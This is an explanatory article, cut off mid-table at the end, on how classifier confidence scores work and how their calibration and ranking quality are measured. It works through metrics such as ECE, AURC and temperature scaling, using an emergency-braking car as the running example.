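# Using classifier confidence to rank failures and inform downstream decisions

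## Confidence scores and the two uses proposed for them

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Along with the label, they usually return a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the label is more likely to be right. A network might label two road images "cow", one with a score of 0.98 and the other with 0.53, and treating those outputs alike seems to ignore useful information.

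*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) proposed two uses for the score. Engineers can use it during design and testing to decide which of the classifier's failures to study first. The system can use it at runtime to decide how far to rely on each label. Both uses depend on what the score measures.

### From an image to a score

The final layers of a classifier network compute one raw number for each class, the logit. A higher logit counts in favour of that class. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so most networks pass them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax value of class j is

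$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{z_r}}$$

The label is the class with the largest softmax value. (That is always the class with the largest logit too, so softmax never changes the label. It only changes the numbers that come with it.)

Suppose a road-scene classifier has three classes and computes logits of 3, 2 and 0 for some image:

| Class | Logit | Exponential of logit | Softmax value |
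|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 3 | 20.09 | 0.7054 |
| Animal | 2 | 7.39 | 0.2595 |
| Clear road | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0351 |

The label is "vehicle". The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), here 0.705, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, put forward as the baseline for spotting errors. Another is the margin between the top two classes, here 0.705 − 0.259 = 0.446. Entropy takes in the whole list of values and measures how widely they spread:

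$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log p_j$$

With natural logarithms, the example gives an entropy of 0.714. High entropy means low confidence. Entropy is 0 when one class has a value of 1 and the others have 0, and it is highest when all the values are equal, reaching log 3 ≈ 1.099 for three classes.

These scores can disagree about which of two predictions is less certain. Suppose one image has softmax values of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. MSP is the same for both. The first image is less certain by margin (0.01 against 0.25), but the second is less certain by entropy (1.04 against 0.74). With only two classes, the scores always rank predictions the same way, because the larger softmax value determines the other one. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score closely related to entropy and found that its results closely followed those of MSP, so the choice of score may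 matter less in practice than this example suggests.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so 103, 102 and 100 would give the same table as 3, 2 and 0. Because the exponential grows fast, modest changes in a logit change the score a lot. For example, raising the "vehicle" logit from 3 to 5 raises MSP from 0.705 to 0.946.

### The 2018 proposal

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia wrote about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They objected that researchers looked for such errors in the network alone and ignored the machine around it. They wanted the analysis to consider whether a misclassification would, for example, make a car crash. Using confidence was one of four items in their programme.

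Dreossi and colleagues argue that a network that outputs only a label discards information the surrounding system could use, so the design of such systems must make use of confidence levels. They add that these levels can direct analysis towards "more egregious failures". They extend the point to any other auxiliary output that comes with the label, including explanations, such as a map of the pixels that most influenced the result. The argument takes one paragraph and gives no threshold or decision rule. Their training experiments also use confidence as part of the quantity the network learns to minimise. The later journal version, *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* by Seshia, Jha and Dreossi, drops the separate item on confidence and keeps confidence only in training.

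At design time, engineers have the true labels, so they know which predictions are wrong and use the score only to sort the mistakes, with a wrong label at 0.99 near the top of the list and one at 0.51 near the bottom. At run time, on the road, nobody has the true label, so the score has to stand in for it, and a low score is the signal to be careful. The run-time use will therefore miss the mistakes at the top of the engineers' list, since a controller that relies on high-scoring predictions will rely on those too.

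The run-time use had already been proposed. Driving software typically consists of a chain of components from sensors to motors, and *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) argues that each component should quantify its uncertainty and pass it forward, because errors propagate down the chain. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the example of a May 2016 crash that killed the driver after the perception software of an assisted-driving system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They suggest that the system might have made a better decision if the software had assigned high uncertainty to that output. If the software had been confident in its mistake, though, the score would not have flagged it.

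Researchers are still calling for what was proposed in 2018, which suggests that it is not yet standard practice. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), an agenda for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends passing uncertainty from perception to the decision-making parts instead of "assuming binary correctness".

### The emergency-braking example

A simulated braking system illustrates both uses. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia built it in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), and the 2018 paper uses it again. A neural network classifies images from a camera facing the road ahead. A controller uses the classification, the car's speed and its distance from any obstacle to regulate acceleration and braking. The car's motion changes the next camera image, so the system forms a closed loop.

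In the original version, radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 metres away. Beyond that range the system relies on the camera, and if the classifier detects an obstacle the controller goes into a warning mode. From the speeds and the distance, the controller computes the time to collision and some related safety indices, and these determine which of four modes it is in:

- safe, in which the car has no need to brake;
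- warning, in which the driver should brake;
- braking, in which the system slows the car by itself;
- collision mitigation, in which a crash is unavoidable and the system brakes fully to limit the damage.

The 2018 paper states a requirement for the whole system: the car must stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle. In signal temporal logic, a language for properties that must hold over a stretch of time, this reads

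$$G_{[0,T]}\left(\lVert x_{ego} - x_{obs} \rVert_2 \geq 2\right)$$

where G means "at every moment" between time 0 and time T, and the two x terms are the positions of the car and the obstacle. The requirement does not mention the classifier at all. An image error matters here only if it brings the car too close.

A second version runs in a driving simulator and has two labels, "cow" and "not cow". The network has eight layers and ends in a softmax. Dreossi and colleagues trained and validated it on 1,000 road images, and it reached 95% accuracy. When the network detects a cow, the car brakes to a stop.

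In both versions the braking logic uses the detection but not the score. If a cow stands in the road and the network labels the image "not cow", the car drives on whether the score is 0.51 or 0.99. Under the run-time proposal, the controller would also receive the score, and at 0.51 it could ease off the accelerator or warn the driver. Under the design-time proposal, an engineer would collect the cow images the network mislabeled and look first at those scored 0.99.

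Ranking failures by confidence score does not account for whether they affect the car's behaviour. In the original version, the radar supplies the distance within 30 metres, so a misclassification at that range may make no difference, even if its score is high.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A low score can come from aleatoric uncertainty, which arises from real ambiguity in the input or the label, or from epistemic uncertainty, which arises from what the model has not learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be at fifty-fifty in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

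Kendall and Gal show both kinds of uncertainty in street scenes, using a network that labels every pixel. Aleatoric uncertainty rises along the edges of objects. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, attributes this to human labelling mistakes in the training images, which occur mostly around boundaries such as the one between pavement and road. On a footpath that the network failed to identify, epistemic uncertainty was high and aleatoric uncertainty was not, apparently because the network had not been trained on similar paving.

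At design time, the source of the uncertainty affects how to address a failure. More photographs of unusual paving should help with the footpath, but more photographs with the same sloppy boundaries will not make the boundaries sharper. At run time, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, the source may be irrelevant to a system that has to answer at once, but it matters for a system that can refuse, wait or gather information.

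A single softmax output does not separate the two. Kendall and Gal note that its values need not capture uncertainty about the model at all. The usual way to split them considers several plausible models and uses an identity about entropy:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + mutual information

The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information, which measures how much the models disagree, is the epistemic part. The average confidence alone does not distinguish the two. For example, two equally plausible models can give "cow" an average confidence of 0.5 in different ways. If both give it 0.5, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives it 1 and the other gives it 0, each model is certain on its own, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

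The distinction is less tidy than it looks. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use much the same pair of opposed models to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Measured by disagreement, the uncertainty is at its maximum. Measured by how many models remain plausible, it is close to zero, because only two are left. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which means that the estimates put inputs in nearly the same order. (They do grant that the split has been useful for structured tasks such as classification.)

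*JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features of the input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For a car, a radar reading might do this when a camera image is ambiguous. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that epistemic uncertainty need not shrink as training data grows. The proof uses two regions of input. All the training data comes from the first, where labels are coin flips, while a hidden fact determines every label in the second. The epistemic term for the second region stays at log 2 however much data comes from the first, but a single labelled example from the second region removes it. For an engineer with a list of failures, "collect more data" is therefore poor advice unless it includes where to collect it.

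### Why the score is not automatically a probability of being right

Softmax values look like probabilities because the formula converts any set of logits into positive numbers that sum to one, even the logits of an untrained network with random weights. The formula also divides the total among the listed classes only, so the values still sum to one when none of those classes fits the image.

Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average maximum softmax probability (MSP) was 91%. The noise contained no digits, so this figure cannot be the chance that the label was right. On three standard image collections of increasing difficulty, the average MSP of wrong answers was 86%, 80% and 66%. These averages are weaker evidence of inaccurate scores than they may seem, because the digit classifier got only 1.69% of its test images wrong. A classifier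 that gave every image a score of 98.3% and was right 98.3% of the time would have perfectly accurate scores, and they would still average 98.3% on its errors.

A calibration test checks whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right by gathering many predictions with scores near 0.9 and counting how many are correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel had a more encouraging result on ranking, finding that wrong answers tended to have lower scores than right ones, even when both were high.

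## Calibration and ranking as separate properties of a score

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a network can give high scores to its wrong answers and even higher scores to its right ones. Calibration concerns the size of the scores, while ranking quality concerns their order, and each has its own measures. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, recommended treating them as separate tasks.

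Suppose a network labels ten test images as "cow" or "not cow" and gets seven right. The table lists its predictions from most to least confident. The last two columns of each row give the result of accepting that row's prediction and all those above it, and withholding the rest.

| Prediction | Confidence | Label | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0 |
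| 2 | 0.96 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | wrong | 30% | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.78 | right | 60% | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.56 | right | 90% | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 0.300 |

### Measuring calibration

A score is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

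$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence.

Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers group them into bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. A calibrated score gives points along the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes this into account by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

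$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{B} n_b \, \lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

Here n is the number of predictions, B the number of bins, n_b the number of predictions in bin b, and a_b and c_b the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. With five bins of width 0.2, the ten predictions fall into three of them:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
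| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.10, and the network is overconfident in every bin.

However, ECE depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of width 0.1, the same predictions give an ECE of 0.216. Ten predictions are far too few for a real estimate, but the problem remains with larger samples. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) warns that estimators of ECE can be strongly biased and that many variants exist, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

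### Measuring ranking quality

The usual test of ranking quality is selective classification, in which the system accepts predictions with confidence above a threshold and withholds the rest. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. For the ten predictions, these are the last column of the first table and the column before it. Geifman and colleagues found that accepting only the more confident half of a network's predictions on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, cut the error rate from about 29% to about 6%.

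The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. For the ten predictions it is the average of the last column, 0.187. Even a perfect ordering would not bring it to zero, because the system has to accept the three wrong predictions eventually. For a classifier with error rate r on n examples, the lowest possible value is

$$\text{AURC}^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{rn} \frac{i}{n(1-r)+i}$$

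which here is (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/10 = 0.065. (As n grows, it approaches r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), or about 0.050 for an error rate of 0.3.) Excess AURC is the difference between the actual and lowest values, here 0.122.

Some of that excess may come from noise in the labels rather than from the score. If some labels are effectively random, no score computed from the image can predict which of those inputs the classifier will get wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) separates this noise from ranking error, which is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong set of inputs, and from other sources such as a model too simple for the task.

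The other common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For error detection, *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The ten predictions make 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Two right predictions score above the error at 0.94, six above the error at 0.70 and all seven above the error at 0.52. The AUROC is therefore 15/21, or 0.714, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published values for language models answering factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

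AURC and AUROC can rank classifiers differently. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) points out that AURC is very sensitive to accuracy, so a more accurate classifier can have a better AURC even if its confidence scores order its predictions less well. AUROC does not account for accuracy, so it is better than AURC for comparing confidence scores but worse for choosing a system to deploy.

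Neither number replaces the curve. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ViT-L/16-384 reached a 2% error rate when it accepted 61.9% of images. No threshold brought EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate below 5%, and at low coverage stricter thresholds raised it. A different score computed from the same logits fixed this. The ten predictions have a similar flaw, because the error at 0.94 makes the error rate higher when only the top three are accepted than when all ten are.

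### Each property without the other

Suppose the network gives all ten images a confidence of 0.70. Seven of the ten are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which three to doubt. Suppose instead that it gives 0.99 to the seven right predictions and 0.97 to the three wrong ones. A threshold of 0.98 would then separate the wrong predictions from the right ones, but the average confidence of about 0.98 is far above the accuracy of 70%.

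| Score | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.100 | 0.714 | 0.187 | 0.122 | 0.197 |
| 0.70 for every image | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.235 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.97 if wrong | 0.284 | 1.000 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.282 |

For the constant score, the AURC assumes that the system breaks ties at random. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. Lower is better. The Brier score rewards both calibration and ranking, and in this example the score with the perfect order has the worst Brier score. An engineer therefore can't tell from the Brier score alone which of the two properties is lacking.

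Near-constant scores occur in practice. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked a small model that answers questions about images to state its confidence, and the average stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 test conditions. On clean photographs, this stated confidence and the probability the model assigned to its own words looked alike in a reliability diagram, but their AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.92. Those AUROCs are weak evidence because the model was right on 99% of about 100 clean images, which leaves roughly one error. The results under strong glare are more informative because they include about 13 errors. There, the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for the probability.

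A constant score can be calibrated because calibration only requires the right average success rate across all predictions with a given score, even if some of them are much more likely to be correct than others. A much stronger condition is that every softmax value equals the true probability of its class given the input. Under that condition, as Cattelan and Silva note, maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the best possible score for choosing which predictions to reject, a result known as Chow's rule. A low ECE is not evidence that a network meets this stronger condition.

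The two defects also differ in how easy they are to repair. Given labelled examples, an engineer could replace 0.99 with 1 and 0.97 with 0, which would make the badly calibrated score perfect on both counts. Nothing similar works for the constant score, because any function of 0.70 gives the same output for all ten images. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a test of medical image models, found this pattern in practice. Recalibration cut ECE by 54% to 77% and changed AUROC by only about 0.001. (AUROC there measures how well a model separates the classes themselves, a different use of the same statistic.)

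### Temperature scaling

The best-known repair for calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{z_r/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 pulls the softmax values towards each other and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy do not change. Engineers choose T by minimising the average −log p for the true class on labelled images held out from training. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this single number was often enough to calibrate a network. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

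At a temperature of 2, the confidence of the first prediction in the table falls from 0.98 to 0.875 and that of the third from 0.94 to 0.798. Average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.695, close to the accuracy of 0.70, and the five-bin ECE drops from 0.100 to 0.054. The order stays exactly as it was, and so do AUROC and AURC. With two classes this always happens, because confidence depends only on the gap Δ between the two logits:

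$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

A larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature. Consistent with this, *Safety-Flag* (2026), a study of language models that moderate content, found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

With three or more classes, the order can change:

| Input | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
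| A | (1, 0, −20) | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| B | (1.75, 0, 0) | 0.742 | 0.545 |

B is the more confident prediction at a temperature of 1, and A is at 2. The general formula explains the swap:

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)/T}}$$

Each rival class adds a term to the sum, and the terms grow with temperature. A has one serious rival and B has two, so B's sum grows faster. The two sums are equal at T = 0.75/ln 2, or about 1.08, and above that temperature A ranks higher than B. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images rank in a different order at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

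How much this matters in practice has to be measured. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps are rare because two inputs tie only at isolated temperatures. I don't think that follows, because two inputs change places whenever they tie at any temperature between 1 and the fitted temperature, which is a much looser condition.

Their experiments provide better support. On three networks trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error but left the gap between the confidence ordering and a perfect ordering largely unchanged.

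Some other calibration methods disrupt the ranking more. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with that bin's accuracy, so predictions that had different scores become tied, and a threshold can no longer separate them.

### Training methods that improve calibration and harm ranking

Other methods change how the network learns. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several that researchers recommend for calibration. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. Label smoothing asks for slightly less than full confidence in the true class. These are the results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small photographs:

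| Training | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.14% | 90.8% | 0.0099 |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 86.9% | 0.0151 |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 90.7% | 0.0107 |

Focal loss cut ECE by more than half but barely changed ranking, while mixup made ranking clearly worse. Label smoothing also improved overall calibration, but it lowered AUROC to 81.9% and raised AURC to 0.0245.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how the methods reduce overconfidence. The methods lower confidence on all examples, including easy ones that the network gets right. Average confidence then matches accuracy better, but the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions overlap more.

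The harm was smaller on harder tasks. On ImageNet, AUROC fell from 85.9% to 85.7% with mixup and to 84.8% with focal loss. The measures sometimes disagreed. For one network on CIFAR-100, mixup improved AURC from 0.0674 to 0.0648 but worsened excess AURC from 0.0358 to 0.0371, as one would expect if accuracy rose while the ordering got worse.

Better calibration does not require worse ranking. Zhu and colleagues also combined two training methods that look for flat minima, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes barely affect performance. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, this reduced ECE to 0.50% and raised AUROC to 93.8%. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a loss derived from AURC, a ranking measure, and obtained competitive calibration.

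Calibration and ranking sometimes fail together. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) tested a fraud detector in ten configurations. Where its AUROC for separating fraud from legitimate cases was at least 0.94, ECE was at most 0.09, and where AUROC was below 0.88, ECE was between 0.18 and 0.37. A hard task can evidently worsen both, so a correlation between them is unsurprising, but it does not make one a substitute for the other.

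### A confidence that orders errors but understates them

*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) examined seven models that turn photographs into 3D geometry. For every pixel, such a model predicts a point in space and a confidence C. In contrast to mixup, the audit found that the confidence scores were useful for ranking predictions but poorly calibrated. Errors here are distances rather than right or wrong labels, but the distinction between calibration and ranking still applies.

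Training minimises the sum over pixels of

$$C e - \alpha \log C$$

where e is the error and α is a constant. For a fixed error, the minimum lies at C = α/e, so α/C serves as the model's implied estimate of its own error. Deng and colleagues compared that estimate with the actual error in 168 combinations of model, dataset and output.

Within images, the median rank correlation between estimated and actual error was 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect order and 0 no relation. It exceeded 0.10, a lenient threshold, in 166 of the 168 combinations. A correlation of 0.43 is moderate, but the estimates clearly carry information about the order of the errors. They were much worse at predicting the size of the errors. In the median combination, the actual error differed from the estimate by a factor of 2.4, and the models were generally most overconfident where their confidence was highest. For one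 model, MASt3R, the actual error was about 2 times the estimate in the lowest confidence bin and 15 times in the highest. Intervals meant to contain 90% of errors contained 57% in the median case.

Longer training did not solve the problem. When Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence output to the optimum of its loss, it was calibrated on the training images and overconfident on new ones. A correction after training worked better. It replaces the estimate σ with

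$$\sigma' = e^{c}\sigma^{b}$$

where c and b are constants fitted to labelled data. As long as b is positive, a larger σ always gives a larger σ′, so the order stays the same. On new scenes from the same dataset, the median factor fell from 2.4 to 1.11. With constants fitted only on other datasets, it was 1.35. Even after correction, about two thirds of individual scenes still had coverage more than five percentage points off target, so good calibration across a dataset did not guarantee it for any one scene.

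The audit also found seven combinations in which confidence ranked pixels acceptably within each image but not when all images were pooled. Someone compiling a single list of failures from many images needs the pooled ranking.

### Calibration when annotators disagree

All these measures depend on which predictions count as right, and people sometimes disagree about that. Datasets usually record the majority vote. If 70% of annotators call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog, the recorded label is "cat", and a network that predicts "cat" with a confidence of 1 looks perfectly calibrated on images like it. Its confidence should be 0.7 if predictions are judged against the label of a randomly chosen annotator.

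In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial dataset with one group of examples on which annotators split 70/30 and two groups of clear examples. Temperature scaling on the majority votes reduced expected calibration error (ECE) measured against those votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE measured against randomly drawn annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature of 0.62 raised confidence because the majority label was always the same on the ambiguous examples, so more confidence always improved the fit.

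The same bias appeared with real annotators. About 51 people labeled each CIFAR-10 test image. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority votes gave a temperature of 2.03 and an ECE of 4.29%, measured against the labels of randomly chosen annotators. Fitting to the full distribution of labels gave a temperature of 3.18 and an ECE of 1.51%. Fitting to one randomly chosen label per image worked about as well. On a language task with 100 annotations per example, fitting to the distribution of labels reduced ECE from 10.55% to 3.22%.

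The appropriate target depends on why annotators disagree. If the category is a matter of judgement, as with some toxic comments, the distribution of their labels may be the best available truth. But if they disagree about whether a blurred shape on the road is a cow, there is a correct answer regardless of their opinions, and a clearer, closer photograph would be a better reference than either the majority label or the distribution.

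### Which use needs which property

If a reviewer has time to check 100 predictions, the system can send the 100 with the lowest confidence, and only the ranking of the scores matters. When *Safety-Flag* withheld the less confident half of moderation decisions, the error rate among the rest was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than when it withheld decisions at random. The size of this reduction tracked ranking quality, not expected calibration error (ECE).

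Dreossi and colleagues proposed sorting known failures by confidence at design time. This use also depends only on the order of the scores. AUROC compares right predictions with wrong ones, so it does not measure the order within a list of only wrong ones. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that the error at 0.94 deserves attention before the error at 0.70. The order can also depend on the temperature. If inputs A and B above were both misclassified, B would come first at a temperature of 1 and A at a temperature of 2, so engineers should choose the temperature before they sort.

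A threshold based on the relative harm of different mistakes needs calibrated confidence. Suppose relying on a wrong label is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary warning. The system should then warn whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 in 10, or equivalently when calibrated confidence is below 0.9. On the original ten predictions, this rule accepts five, and one of them is wrong, an error rate of 20%. At a temperature of 2, the highest confidence is 0.875, so the same rule warns on all ten images even though their order has not changed.

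An engineer can choose a threshold from a risk-coverage curve without a calibrated score, for example by finding the threshold that accepts the most predictions while keeping their error rate below 2%. This requires labelled images similar to those the system will process in use, and it fixes the threshold for one error target. If the consequences of a decision change with the situation, as the harm from missing an obstacle does with a car's speed, a calibrated score lets the controller compute a new threshold that accounts for the change.

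## Why softmax confidence can mislead

A confidence threshold that engineers choose using labelled images is reliable only for similar images. A car's camera will also capture fog, dirt on the lens and animals that were missing from the training set. These are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Softmax confidence has known weaknesses under shift, though some matter less in practice than the mathematics suggests.

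### Softmax ignores the level of the logits

Logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a confidence of 0.881, because softmax depends only on the gap between them. Temperature scaling does not separate the two pairs either, since it changes both gaps equally. Yet (12, 10) could come from an image with strong evidence of both "cow" and "vehicle", while (2, 0) could come from a blurred image with little evidence of anything. Ulmer and Cinà (2021) point out in *Know Your Limits* that, in the extreme case where a feature of the input adds the same amount to every logit, the softmax output does not respond to that feature, however large it gets.

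In practice, the level may carry little information of its own. The last layer of a network computes each logit from a list of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers extract from the image:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Here h is the list of features, and w_i and b_i are the weights and bias for class i. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) proved in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that, under simplifying assumptions, the training loss is lowest when the biases are zero and the weight vectors have equal lengths and spread out evenly. Such vectors sum to zero, so the logits do too. Such a two-class network could output (1, −1) but never (2, 0) or (12, 10), and softmax would have no separate level to discard. Weak evidence would instead reduce the gap between the logits. If blur halved all the features, (1, −1) would become (0.5, −0.5), and confidence would fall from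 0.881 to 0.731.

Trained networks come fairly close to this arrangement. Pearce and colleagues examined five of them and found small biases and roughly evenly spaced weights of similar length. When there were many classes, the weights of related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions, so the logits of a real network may not cancel exactly.

### Scaling an input drives confidence towards 1

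Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what looks like a more serious result about networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

For any image, each unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The patterns divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear function. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it.

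Now multiply every pixel of an image x by a growing number α. The input αx moves along a straight line, and it cannot leave a region and come back, because by convexity the stretch in between would belong to that region too. With only finitely many regions to pass through, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

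where v_k and a_k are the weights and constant for class k in that last region. If c is the class whose logit grows fastest, it eventually has the largest logit, and

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq c} e^{\alpha (v_k - v_c) \cdot x \, + \, a_k - a_c}}$$

Every (v_k − v_c) · x is negative, so each term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and MSP approaches 1.

Suppose that multiplying an image's pixels by α gives a "cow" logit of 0.3α + 1 and a "not cow" logit of 0.1α + 2. At α = 1 the label is "not cow" with a confidence of 0.690. At α = 10 it is "cow" with 0.731, and at α = 40 it is "cow" with 0.999, although multiplying the pixels has not made the image any more like a cow. With a temperature of 2, the confidence still reaches 0.999, but only at α = 75.

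The theorem has four conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers all qualify, as do average and max pooling, provided that the activation functions are ReLUs or a similar type.
- No two classes may have identical weights v in the same region. Hein and colleagues call this a very mild condition and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it.
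- The result holds for almost every x. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth.
- The input must be able to grow without limit.

Softmax is only partly responsible for overconfidence far from the training data, which arises when the differences between logits keep growing. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which use softmax but have logits that depend on the distance to training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

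Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, showed that confidence can approach 1 only if the top logit's lead over every other logit grows without limit. Layer normalisation prevents this by rescaling each input's features to a standard size. Batch normalisation may not, because it rescales features using statistics from the training data. Many recent image networks use layer normalisation, so the theorem does not apply to them, but their logit leads can still be large. With two classes, a lead of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995. Rashid and colleagues propose adding an "unfamiliar" class whose logit grows with the square of the features, which provably stops confidence in the original classes from approaching 1.

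The pixel values of a photograph can't grow without limit, because they must stay within a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested whether scaling an input could still produce confident predictions on valid images. They multiplied random noise by the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixels back to the valid range, and on every dataset at least 98.7% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95%. These images are valid but very odd. At α = 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, so the picture is mostly white with scattered specks.

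Unfamiliar images of a more ordinary kind better represent what a camera will capture. The table shows the average MSP of two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues trained the first in the usual way and trained the second to assign equal probability to all classes on noise and on images close to noise.

| Images | Usual training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
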